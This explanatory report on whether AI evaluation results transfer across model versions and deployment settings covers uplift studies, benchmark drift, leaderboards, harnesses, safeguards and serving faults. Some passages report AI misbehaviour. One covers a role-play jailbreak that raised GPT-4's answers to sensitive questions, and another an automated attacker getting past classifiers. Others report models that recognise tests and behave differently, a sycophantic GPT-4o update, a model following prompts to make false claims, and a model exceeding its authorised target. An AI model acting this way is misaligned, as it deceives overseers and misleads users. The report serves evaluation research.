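METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead studied a whole company, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. Its main conclusion, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with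 a lot of uncertainty.

This assessment covers effects that a trial of individual tasks would miss, such as researchers choosing more ambitious projects because they have AI. But it compares Anthropic with its own past, and no similar company went without AI over the same period, so METR had to rely on argument to rule out other causes, such as faster growth in computing power. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers can't fully check the reasoning. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

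### Reproducing research papers

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small uplift study on nearly the same kind of work as CORE-Bench tests. People tried, with and without an agent, to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science.

Five of the researchers, all with a master's degree in data science, acted as participants. Each attempted ten papers, five with the agent and five without, in an order set in advance, making 50 attempts in total. Random assignment ensured that at least one person tried each paper with the agent and at least one without it. People working without the agent could search the web but had to avoid AI-written summaries. Attempts were limited to three hours each.

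Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it, so the agent cut the time by a little more than half. The true benefit on these papers was probably larger, because five of the 25 attempts without the agent hit the time limit, while none of the attempts with it did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it did all the work after a person started it. Participants found it most useful for setting up the software and running the code.

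The agent was OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting, a combination that had scored 97.4% on the corrected benchmark. In this case a high score accompanied a large uplift, which is easier to believe here than it would be for most benchmarks because the people in the study were doing almost the same work as the benchmark tasks.

Even so, nobody could have worked out the factor of 2.11 from the score, because the factor depends on how long people need without help. If every paper had come with perfect instructions, a person might have finished in ten minutes without the agent, leaving it little time to save. The score also counts correct answers, while the uplift study mainly measured time. The researchers had no independently verified results for the 20 papers, so they couldn't tell whether people using the agent were more or less likely to be right.

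With only five participants, the result may not hold for other researchers. The participants were also among the study's authors and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations could have affected how hard they worked. Reproducing a paper quickly isn't always the goal, because someone who works through the code by hand may learn more about the paper.

METR's developers in 2025 used older models on code they knew well and had to satisfy reviewers, while Nadgir and colleagues' participants used a newer model on unfamiliar code and had a specific result to reproduce. All of these differences favour a speedup in the later study, so the change from a slowdown to a large speedup can't be credited to better models alone.

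### Output across whole companies

Companies care about how much finished software they produce, which a single task in a trial may not reflect. Researchers can study this with records from ordinary work. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests (proposed changes) when developers used AI, but no statistically significant increase in completed software.

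Code review may explain the difference. The average time to review and accept a change rose from about 7 days to 10.5, and reviewers left 35% more comments on each one. A developer could finish sooner with AI and still slow down the team. METR's trials would have missed most of the added review time because they counted the time developers spent on their own tasks, including revisions, but not the time their colleagues spent reviewing the code.

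The amount of code is a poor measure of productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks expected to take the same time. A study that counted only lines would have reported a large gain, even though the tasks took longer. The researchers avoided this problem by having developers define each task before learning whether they could use AI for it.

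Without random assignment, though, records from ordinary work can't show how much AI affected output. Suppose teams that adopt AI go from 100 finished code changes a month to 130, while teams that don't adopt it go from 100 to 115. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimated effect of 15 code changes a month. The estimate is correct only if the adopters' output would otherwise have grown as much as the other teams' output did. If managers gave AI first to the teams with the most urgent projects, those teams' output might have grown faster anyway.

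Slower reviews could have other causes, such as staff cuts or harder projects. A company could separate these from the effect of AI by randomly choosing which teams get AI first, then comparing how much working software each team delivers. Such a trial would also account for reviewers' time, if reviewers are on the same team as the developers whose code they check.

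## Checking whether a result holds for another checkpoint or release

By the time a company finishes such a trial, its developers may be using a newer model. Whether the result also applies to that model depends on what the provider changed.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly told prime numbers from composite ones 84.0% of the time, and the June version 51.1%, about the same as guessing. Zou, quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, thought it very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse, though some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

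Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study had found changed behaviour but no evidence of lost ability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Both versions were mostly guessing, so a test made up entirely of primes made the March version look more capable than it was.

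The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, which added 500 composites drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000. The March version may still have relied on a shortcut. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is obvious from the last digit. A model that identified only those as composite and called every other number prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors to prevent this.

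The gap also depended on the wording of the prompt, which included an instruction to reason step by step. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its replies averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9.

On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version of the model to 10% for the June version. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the March version still scored 52% and the June version scored 70%. People whose software ran the code directly had good reason to complain about the update, but the 10% was a poor measure of the model's programming ability.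 With only 50 problems, the rise from 52% to 70% could be partly luck.

A model's answers can also change much more than its score does. Between two versions of GPT-4, accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of the answers changed. Between two versions of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of the answers changed. Two versions with nearly the same score can therefore give a patient different advice.

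### What later training can change

Most of a language model's general knowledge comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a model's abilities to stay largely the same between updates because companies rarely repeat pre-training. That expectation is less safe now that companies also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and can make it much better at mathematics and programming after pre-training.

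A checkpoint that evaluators test before release may still go through any of these steps:

| Step | What developers do | What can improve | What can get worse or become hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further training | Train on more examples or reward success on tasks | Skills the model practises, including the use of tools | Skills the new training neglects, or the ability to follow an old prompt's format |
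| Safety training | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Resistance to misuse | Answers on dangerous or borderline subjects, even if the model still has the knowledge |
| Merging | Combine the weights of several versions, often by averaging them | Skills that different versions learned separately | Skills that depend on conflicting changes to the weights |
| Distillation | Train a model, usually a smaller one, on a larger model's outputs | The smaller model's performance on similar tasks | Rare knowledge and skills missing from the examples |

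Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4 that it was supposed to decline. The March version answered 21% of them directly, and the June version answered 5%. When the questions were placed inside a story telling the model to act as an amoral chatbot, those shares rose to 78% and 31%. The update had made GPT-4 harder to misuse, but the June version still answered some questions inside the story that it declined when asked plainly.

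For this reason, evaluators often test a version that has had little or no safety training, but that version doesn't always score highest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites OpenAI's report on o1, in which the version with safety measures did better on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. Training the model never to refuse may have damaged some of its other abilities. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should test both versions and use the higher score.

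STREAM also warns that early checkpoints are often less capable than the model a company eventually releases. A low score on an early checkpoint is therefore much less reassuring if months of training follow, though a high score is still a reason for caution.

### Dated versions and moving names

Providers usually sell access to models through an API, which lets other software call a model by name. In 2023, `gpt-4-0613` was a pinned release from 13 June, while `gpt-4` was a moving name for whichever version OpenAI offered as standard. With a moving name, the provider promises only to keep a model available, so customers' software keeps working but its answers may come from different weights. Even a dated name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, because a provider can serve the same weights differently.

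*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that can refer to different versions over time. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A researcher who had recorded only the model's name would have had no sign that the two results might come from different versions.

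Regular testing can help date such a change. *ChatLog* (2023) reports monthly results for ChatGPT, with notable shifts from March to April and from June to July. On a reading test that gives partial credit, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. A sudden shift between stable months suggests that OpenAI updated the model, but only OpenAI could confirm it. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got weaker but objected to the lack of release notes, because developers couldn't build dependable software on a system that changed without explanation.

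Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated model versions available for only a few months. Once a version is retired, outsiders can't repeat a study on it or run it on a new benchmark. They can re-grade saved answers, but they can't try a better prompt. Models with published weights are safer to use in research that others may want to repeat, because anyone can keep a copy.

Leaderboards also retire models. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 205 of the site's 243 public models had quietly stopped appearing in these contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The rating method treats each model's strength as fixed and estimates it from wins and losses against other models. A retired model is no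 longer compared with new models or tested on new kinds of prompt, so its rating becomes harder to compare with those of models still in the contests.

### A leaderboard entry and a withdrawn update

Sometimes a score comes from a version that the public never gets. In April 2025, Meta's Chatbot Arena entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Singh and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

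"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Testing many variants is a sensible way to choose a product, but the winner's score is likely to be too high. Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points above the variants' true level. A fresh test of the chosen variant would remove this advantage. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they disclosed it and also ran an experiment with their own submissions.

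A new release can also change in ways that the usual benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model agreed with users too readily. A model might score the same on an engine repair exam before and after such an update, but an amateur who asks "It's the carburettor, isn't it?" could get worse advice from the new version, and the uplift could fall.

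### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated computer networks. One simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint with the same name completed it in 6 of 10.

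The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but these 20 attempts alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the checkpoints were equally capable. If 9 of the 20 attempts were going to succeed with either checkpoint, randomly dividing the attempts into two groups of ten would put six or more successes in the newer checkpoint's group 18.5% of the time. Including splits at least as uneven in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. The estimated improvement is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −12 to +60.

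They don't establish that the two were equally good either, since the interval includes very large improvements. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the sample-size formula used earlier for uplift trials would require about 43 attempts per checkpoint. AISI has since released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops when the estimate is precise enough. Evaluators should set the required precision in advance, because stopping as soon as one model appears better produces too many false differences.

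The comparison also depends on matching conditions. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt in both months, but it doesn't report whether the rest of the harness stayed the same. An unexplained difference in GPT-5.5's results gives a small reason for doubt. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 2 successes in 10 on the same simulation, while AISI's May figure is 3 in 10.

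Other evidence does suggest the newer checkpoint was stronger. It completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, an exact test combining both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found the newer checkpoint much stronger, about seven months ahead of the trend.

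Epoch AI also explains how the shared name misled people. The earlier checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and some published benchmark scores came from it. People who thought Anthropic had exaggerated were sometimes right about the earlier checkpoint. But the companies Anthropic had invited to use Mythos Preview received the stronger checkpoint on 7 April, so AISI's first result was for a model those companies weren't using.

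### Carrying a score over to a new version

Someone who wants to reuse an old score should first record the dated model name or checkpoint, the test date, the prompts, the harness and the budget that produced it. They should also save the model's full answers, because new questions about the model may come up after the provider has retired it.

The next step is to choose a fixed set of items and run both versions on it in the same harness. A random sample from the original benchmark works well, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing the new version's answers. Using only questions that the old version got right would make almost any successor look worse, because some of those right answers may have been lucky. If the old version gets a question right half the time, even an identical copy would fail it on half of the reruns.

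Running the old version twice shows how much its answers vary without any update. When Chen and colleagues repeated an opinion survey with GPT-3.5, the March version's answers changed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. The two versions gave different answers on 27% of questions, far more than ordinary variation would explain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises this study and similar ones for not stating how small a change they could have detected.

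The evaluator should then compare the two versions' scores item by item and read the answers that changed. A new version may fail because it has less knowledge, refuses more often or puts its answer in the wrong format. Each cause calls for a different response. A harness that can't parse the new format, for instance, is simple to repair. In a LangChain question-answering program, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between March and June 2023, partly because the March version hadn't produced the format the program expected.

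Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether the old score still applies, such as an equivalence test. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, in advance and accepts the versions as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions. This allows a 5% risk of error at each end of the margin. As in an uplift trial, the lack of a significant difference isn't enough to show equivalence.

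Suppose the repair shop will accept a change of up to 3 points on the 200-question exam. The old version gets 180 questions right and the new one 178.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 171 | 9 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 13 |

The new version scored 1 point lower, with a standard error of 2.0 points, calculated from the 16 questions that only one version got right. The 90% interval runs from −4.3 to +2.3 points. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the versions also fail the equivalence test because the new one could be more than 3 points worse. The shop has too few questions to tell whether the two versions perform equally well.

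If the two versions are in fact equally accurate, the number of questions needed for a 90% chance of passing is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.645)² × (share of questions that only one version gets right) / margin²

With a share of 8% and a margin of 3 points, the comparison requires 10.8 × 0.08 / 0.0009, or about 960 questions. A 5-point margin would require about 350. The margin should depend on how large a change would alter the decision, not on how many questions it requires.

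Some decisions depend on only one end of the interval. A developer that has shown a checkpoint is too weak to be dangerous needs to know that the release isn't much stronger. In this example, a developer with a 3-point margin would be satisfied, because the upper limit is 2.3 points. A shop that wants its customers to get equally good advice should worry about the lower limit of −4.3.

When developers tested only a version other than the one they released, STREAM asks them to estimate how much the two differ in capability. It acknowledges that no standard method exists and accepts even a brief description in words. That seems too lenient when the tested version scored just below a danger threshold. Developers normally still have both versions at release and could run them on the same test items.

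### Models that change during an uplift study

In the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on the 28th of 39 session days and to Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. Participants could therefore use GPT-5 for at most 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for at most five, and they could switch between models freely. The result measures the effect of a changing set of models and provides little evidence about GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 alone.

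Comparing the AI group's progress before and after day 28 wouldn't isolate the effect of GPT-5, because participants had also gained weeks of practice and moved on to other tasks. Comparing the AI and internet groups over only the first 27 sessions would be fair, because participants were randomly assigned. This would estimate the effect of the original models, although fewer people had finished anything by then.

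Researchers who want a result for one model can use a pinned release and ask the provider to keep it available until the trial ends. To also measure what a new release adds, they can randomly assign half of the AI group to it and keep the other half on the old one. METR's pilot with two Anthropic models used a similar comparison from the start.

Showing that two releases provide the same uplift requires many participants. Suppose about 70% of amateurs repair their engine with either release, and the shop will accept a difference of up to 10 percentage points. An equivalence test with a 90% chance of passing would need roughly 450 amateurs per group. Each group contains different people, so their results can't be paired the way two releases' answers to the same exam question can.

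A cheaper check is to send the new version the messages that participants wrote during the original trial, then have experts compare its advice with the old version's. This preserves the vague and incomplete questions that benchmarks tend to leave out. It works best for first messages, because later ones depended on the old model's replies. When researchers reran the laboratory trial's cloning questions on 2026 models, the new advice was clearly better. In such cases, the old uplift estimate is probably too low for the new release, but this check can't measure by how much.

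## Checking whether a result holds in the deployment setting

A model can perform better or worse in deployment than it did in testing, even if its weights stay the same. The business offering it to customers may use different software, instructions and safeguards from the company that tested it, and customers may ask questions that the test didn't cover.

### Harness and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

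The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. With it, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so the model can keep using it.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
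| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with another company's model, because both models get the same interface. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do in software that uses OpenAI's features. A customer whose own software discards the model's reasoning after each step shouldn't expect the higher figure.

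TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so in a fair comparison Astra led by 55 points, not 92.

But TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the harness alone explained Astra's 99.9%, Sol should have come much closer to it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used its own harness and a different set of games.

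OpenAI found two reasons for Sol's low score with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material, as ChatGPT does. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. It also reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

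Tools can matter just as much, depending on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools on a test of reading specialised charts, and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the images. On questions about long professional documents, tools made almost no difference (85.4% without and 85.1% with).

The input format is also part of the harness. On a set of questions about old US Treasury documents, Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the text. Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards, scored 57.9% when Databricks, the benchmark's creator, supplied images of the pages. Other differences between the two harnesses may explain part of the gap, but a business with scanned records should test the model on scans.

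### Reasoning budget

The effect of extra reasoning can depend on the harness. Astra's score rose by 45 points between the low and maximum reasoning settings with the Standard harness, but its scores at the six settings differed by only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the benefit of more reasoning measured in one harness will be the same in another.

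More reasoning can also lower a score. FrontierCode tests whether a model can write code changes that a project could accept without further edits. Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, with 50.9% on the main set. At higher settings, it solved more of the problems but also made more small, unrequested edits in other files, which the benchmark counts as failures. Someone who has to approve every edit would probably agree with that rule, but a hobbyist might not mind an extra comment in the code.

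Developers often publish scores at the maximum setting, as Anthropic does for most of its benchmarks, but a product may use a lower one to save time and money. The resulting drop in performance can be small. In one independent comparison of professional work, Fable 5.1's second-highest setting matched its maximum within the margin of error and produced about 25% less output. A setting that raises the benchmark score could still reduce uplift if replies become so slow that users stop waiting for them.

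### System prompt

Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 handles long conversations about suicide and self-harm, using another model to simulate the user. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of conversations (±14 points). With the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, the figure was 94% (±7). Anthropic ran both tests without its additional production safeguards, so those safeguards can't explain the improvement.

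A developer who builds a counselling app on the same weights therefore shouldn't cite the 94% unless the app's prompt has similar safety instructions. Even then, the developer should test the exact prompt, because another part of it could weaken those instructions.

A system prompt can also make a model's answers worse. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on a test of honesty under pressure because it more often followed system prompts that told it to make false claims. Safety instructions can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, although the increase was small for Fable 5.1, which refused none in Anthropic's main test without a system prompt and 0.34% with the claude.ai prompt.

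### Tests with safeguards on and off

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with classifiers that flag risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

In benchmarks, as in uplift trials, tests with safeguards off estimate what the model's weights can do, and tests with safeguards on estimate what a product's users get, including refusals and false alarms. A high score with safeguards off doesn't show that ordinary customers can use the ability, but vetted users may have access to it, and other people might if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

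The difference was very large in cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test using flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. With safeguards on, the classifiers consistently flagged the tasks in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's results were nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

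Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. It bases this on a comparison of the two models' test results, not of people working with and without AI. The conclusion also applies only to requests like those tested, because Fable 5.1 itself handles any request that the classifiers don't flag.

Safeguards may also affect ordinary technical work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 scientific and engineering tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. An approximate 95% interval for the gap, based on the standard errors Anthropic gives, runs from 0 to 10 points, so the loss in performance for users could be negligible or substantial.

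Turning off the classifiers doesn't remove refusals that the model learned in training. For some biology tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version that didn't have this refusal training and is in effect a different checkpoint.

Readers need to check which safeguards were on for each result, because they may not be able to infer this from the model's name. Anthropic ran most of its Mythos 5.1 capability tests with no safeguards, but in one audit of the model's behaviour it kept every classifier on except the cyber ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for Astra. Unless OpenAI also tested Astra without those safeguards, this comparison is not evidence that Astra's weights behave better.

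Developers also need to know how well safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that tried to get useful answers from Fable 5.1 to 200 harmful or dual-use questions and succeeded on two. This result provides little evidence about what the weights can do without safeguards or how often the classifiers block legitimate users, which require separate tests.

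Companies can change safeguards without changing the model. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter post, recounts that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some hidden safeguards that made the model less effective on certain requests about developing advanced AI. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced them within 48 hours with a visible switch to another model and revised its system card to match. An evaluator who encountered the hidden safeguards could have mistaken their effect for a lack of ability.

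### Fallback to another model

When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model may answer it. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* explains that customers can set Fable 5 either to refuse flagged requests or to pass them to Opus 4.8. Two customers with the same product can therefore get different results.

Even a few fallbacks can make a ranking uncertain. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 three attempts at each of 108 office and web tasks in the Toolathlon benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, while Claude Opus 5, tested without classifiers or fallback, scored 80.6%. In 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, did some or all of the work. Classifiers ended another four attempts, which counted as failures.

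Without safeguards, Fable 5.1's score would have been between 74.4% (if Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 11 of its attempts and Fable 5.1 would have failed in all 15) and 82.4% (if Opus 4.8 failed in all 11 and Fable 5.1 would have succeeded in all 15). Opus 5's score is within this range, so readers can't tell from the published totals which of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would do better with safeguards off.

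Scores also depend on how a test treats tasks in which safeguards intervene. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 zero for these tasks in a test of operating a computer through its screen. In other tests, the fallback model could still earn marks. A zero is fair for a product that stops when safeguards intervene, but it understates the results of one that passes the task to a fallback model.

Fallback can also change how safely a system behaves. Anthropic found slightly worse behaviour on several measures when Fable 5.1 handed conversations to other models. Those models were more willing to help with misuse but less able to give useful help, so a count of harmful replies doesn't measure the total risk.

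### Serving faults and numerical precision

Customers can get worse answers because of the computers that run a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected Claude in August and September of that year, none of which was caused by the model's weights.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of requests initially and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first message, so some of these people had repeated trouble.

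The fault's frequency also varied between companies selling access to the same model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. A test on either service would probably have missed a problem that many of Anthropic's direct customers noticed.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, and code could contain obvious errors. The fault affected Anthropic's own service but not Amazon's or Google's.

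The third bug involved numerical precision. Some parts of the system stored probabilities in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely one. When Anthropic rewrote this code, it removed an earlier workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast but approximate search for the most likely tokens. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

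Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A rare fault is also hard to see in an average score. If a model normally scores 90% and a fault makes it answer 0.8% of requests wrongly, its score falls to 89.3%. An evaluator would need about 31,000 independent answers from before the fault and 31,000 from after it to have a 90% chance of detecting that drop, by the sample-size formula used earlier for uplift trials.

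Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. Testing those systems matters because a laboratory copy of the model wouldn't have had the routing fault.

### Testing whether two services give the same answers

Anyone can download an open model's weights, so several companies may sell access to the same model but run it differently. One might store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and another might cut answers short or format prompts incorrectly. Even a tiny rounding difference can change one word, which can then change the rest of the answer.

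Comparing benchmark scores can reveal these differences, but it can miss changes that don't affect the scores. A more sensitive method is to test whether two services have the same output distribution, meaning that each possible answer is as likely from one as from the other.

Suppose a researcher asks a reference copy of an open model 100 times to name one part of a lawnmower engine, and it answers "carburettor" 60 times and "piston" 40 times. A commercial service with the same settings answers "carburettor" 40 times and "piston" 60 times. Both would score 100%, because every answer is correct.

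To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher pools the 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100, records the gap between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. A gap of at least 20 answers in either direction occurs in only about 0.7% of the splits, so the two services probably have different output distributions.

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers need a way to measure how similar two texts are. They can then apply the same shuffling method to that measure. They should use many prompts, because a fault that affects only long conversations won't appear in one-word answers.

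The test can't show which service is better or why they differ. A researcher who finds a difference should run a benchmark on both services to see whether the difference matters. If the test detects no difference, a small or rare one is still possible, especially with few samples.

### Real users and requests

A benchmark's average depends on its mix of questions. On the repair exam, the model's 90% might combine 100% on questions about tools with 80% on an equal number about diagnosis. If nine in ten of the shop's customers ask about diagnosis, the expected score on their questions is:

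0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%

The same calculation works for uplift. If complete beginners gain 35 percentage points from the model and experienced amateurs gain 5, the average gain in a trial with equal numbers of each is 20 points. In a shop where 80% of the customers are experienced amateurs and the rest are complete beginners, the expected average gain is 11 points.

Reweighting a result this way works only for kinds of questions and people that the study included. It also assumes that customers' questions are as clear as the exam's, which is doubtful because people in the UK medical trial often left out important details.

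The mix of requests also determines how often safeguards intervene. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless cybersecurity work. A security firm could therefore get much weaker results from the same product than a repair shop would.

A result may also depend on the language used in the test. Anthropic notes that the quality of the model's output varies by language, and that most conversations in its automated behaviour audit are in English. A company whose customers mainly speak Hindi therefore needs results in Hindi.

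### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. It matters for deployment if the model then behaves differently than it would with ordinary users.

Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos 5.1's training. An automated rater checked the model's written reasoning for evidence that the model was considering a grader the task hadn't mentioned. By the end of training, the rater found this in about 5% of attempts at tasks about alignment or about being helpful, honest and harmless. The rate was much higher in long programming tasks, where more than half of attempts showed it early in the main phase of training.

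The 5% may be too low because it covers only awareness that appears in writing. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a simulated conversation about emotional support, nobody mentioned grading, but the tool's output included the phrase "reward-model scoring example". This is a sign of unspoken awareness, although the translations may be inaccurate. Most of the conversations Anthropic examined this way came from an early version of the model and were chosen because monitoring had flagged them, so they can't show how common unspoken awareness is.

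Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in 10% of conversations when it doesn't recognise a test and in none when it does. If it recognises 5% of test conversations, evaluators will measure a harmful rate of 9.5%, close to what ordinary users would experience. If it recognises 80%, they will measure only 2%.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In some of the conversations Anthropic examined, the model complied with a harmful request even though its internal activity suggested it had recognized the situation as a fake scenario testing whether it would refuse. It might have refused the same request from a real user.

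Results about refusals and honesty are less certain to carry over to a product than results about knowledge. A model could deliberately do badly on a knowledge test, but Anthropic reviewed 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities and found no signs of this that would have changed the results. To check whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, evaluators can rebuild tests from real conversations, remove obvious clues that they are tests, and compare the results with what monitoring finds after release.

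### One model in three settings

Suppose the workshop trial found an uplift of 30 percentage points, and a shop now offers the same model to its customers on a tablet. The table compares this setting with those of the original exam and the trial.

| Layer | Repair exam | Workshop trial | Shop's tablet | Retest the exam score? | Retest the uplift? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Pinned release | Same release | Same release | No | No |
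| Harness and tools | Text only | App that accepts photos | Same app | Yes | No |
| Reasoning budget | Maximum | Medium | Medium | Yes | No |
| System prompt | None | Asks for one step at a time | Also promotes the shop's parts | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Off | On | On | Yes | No |
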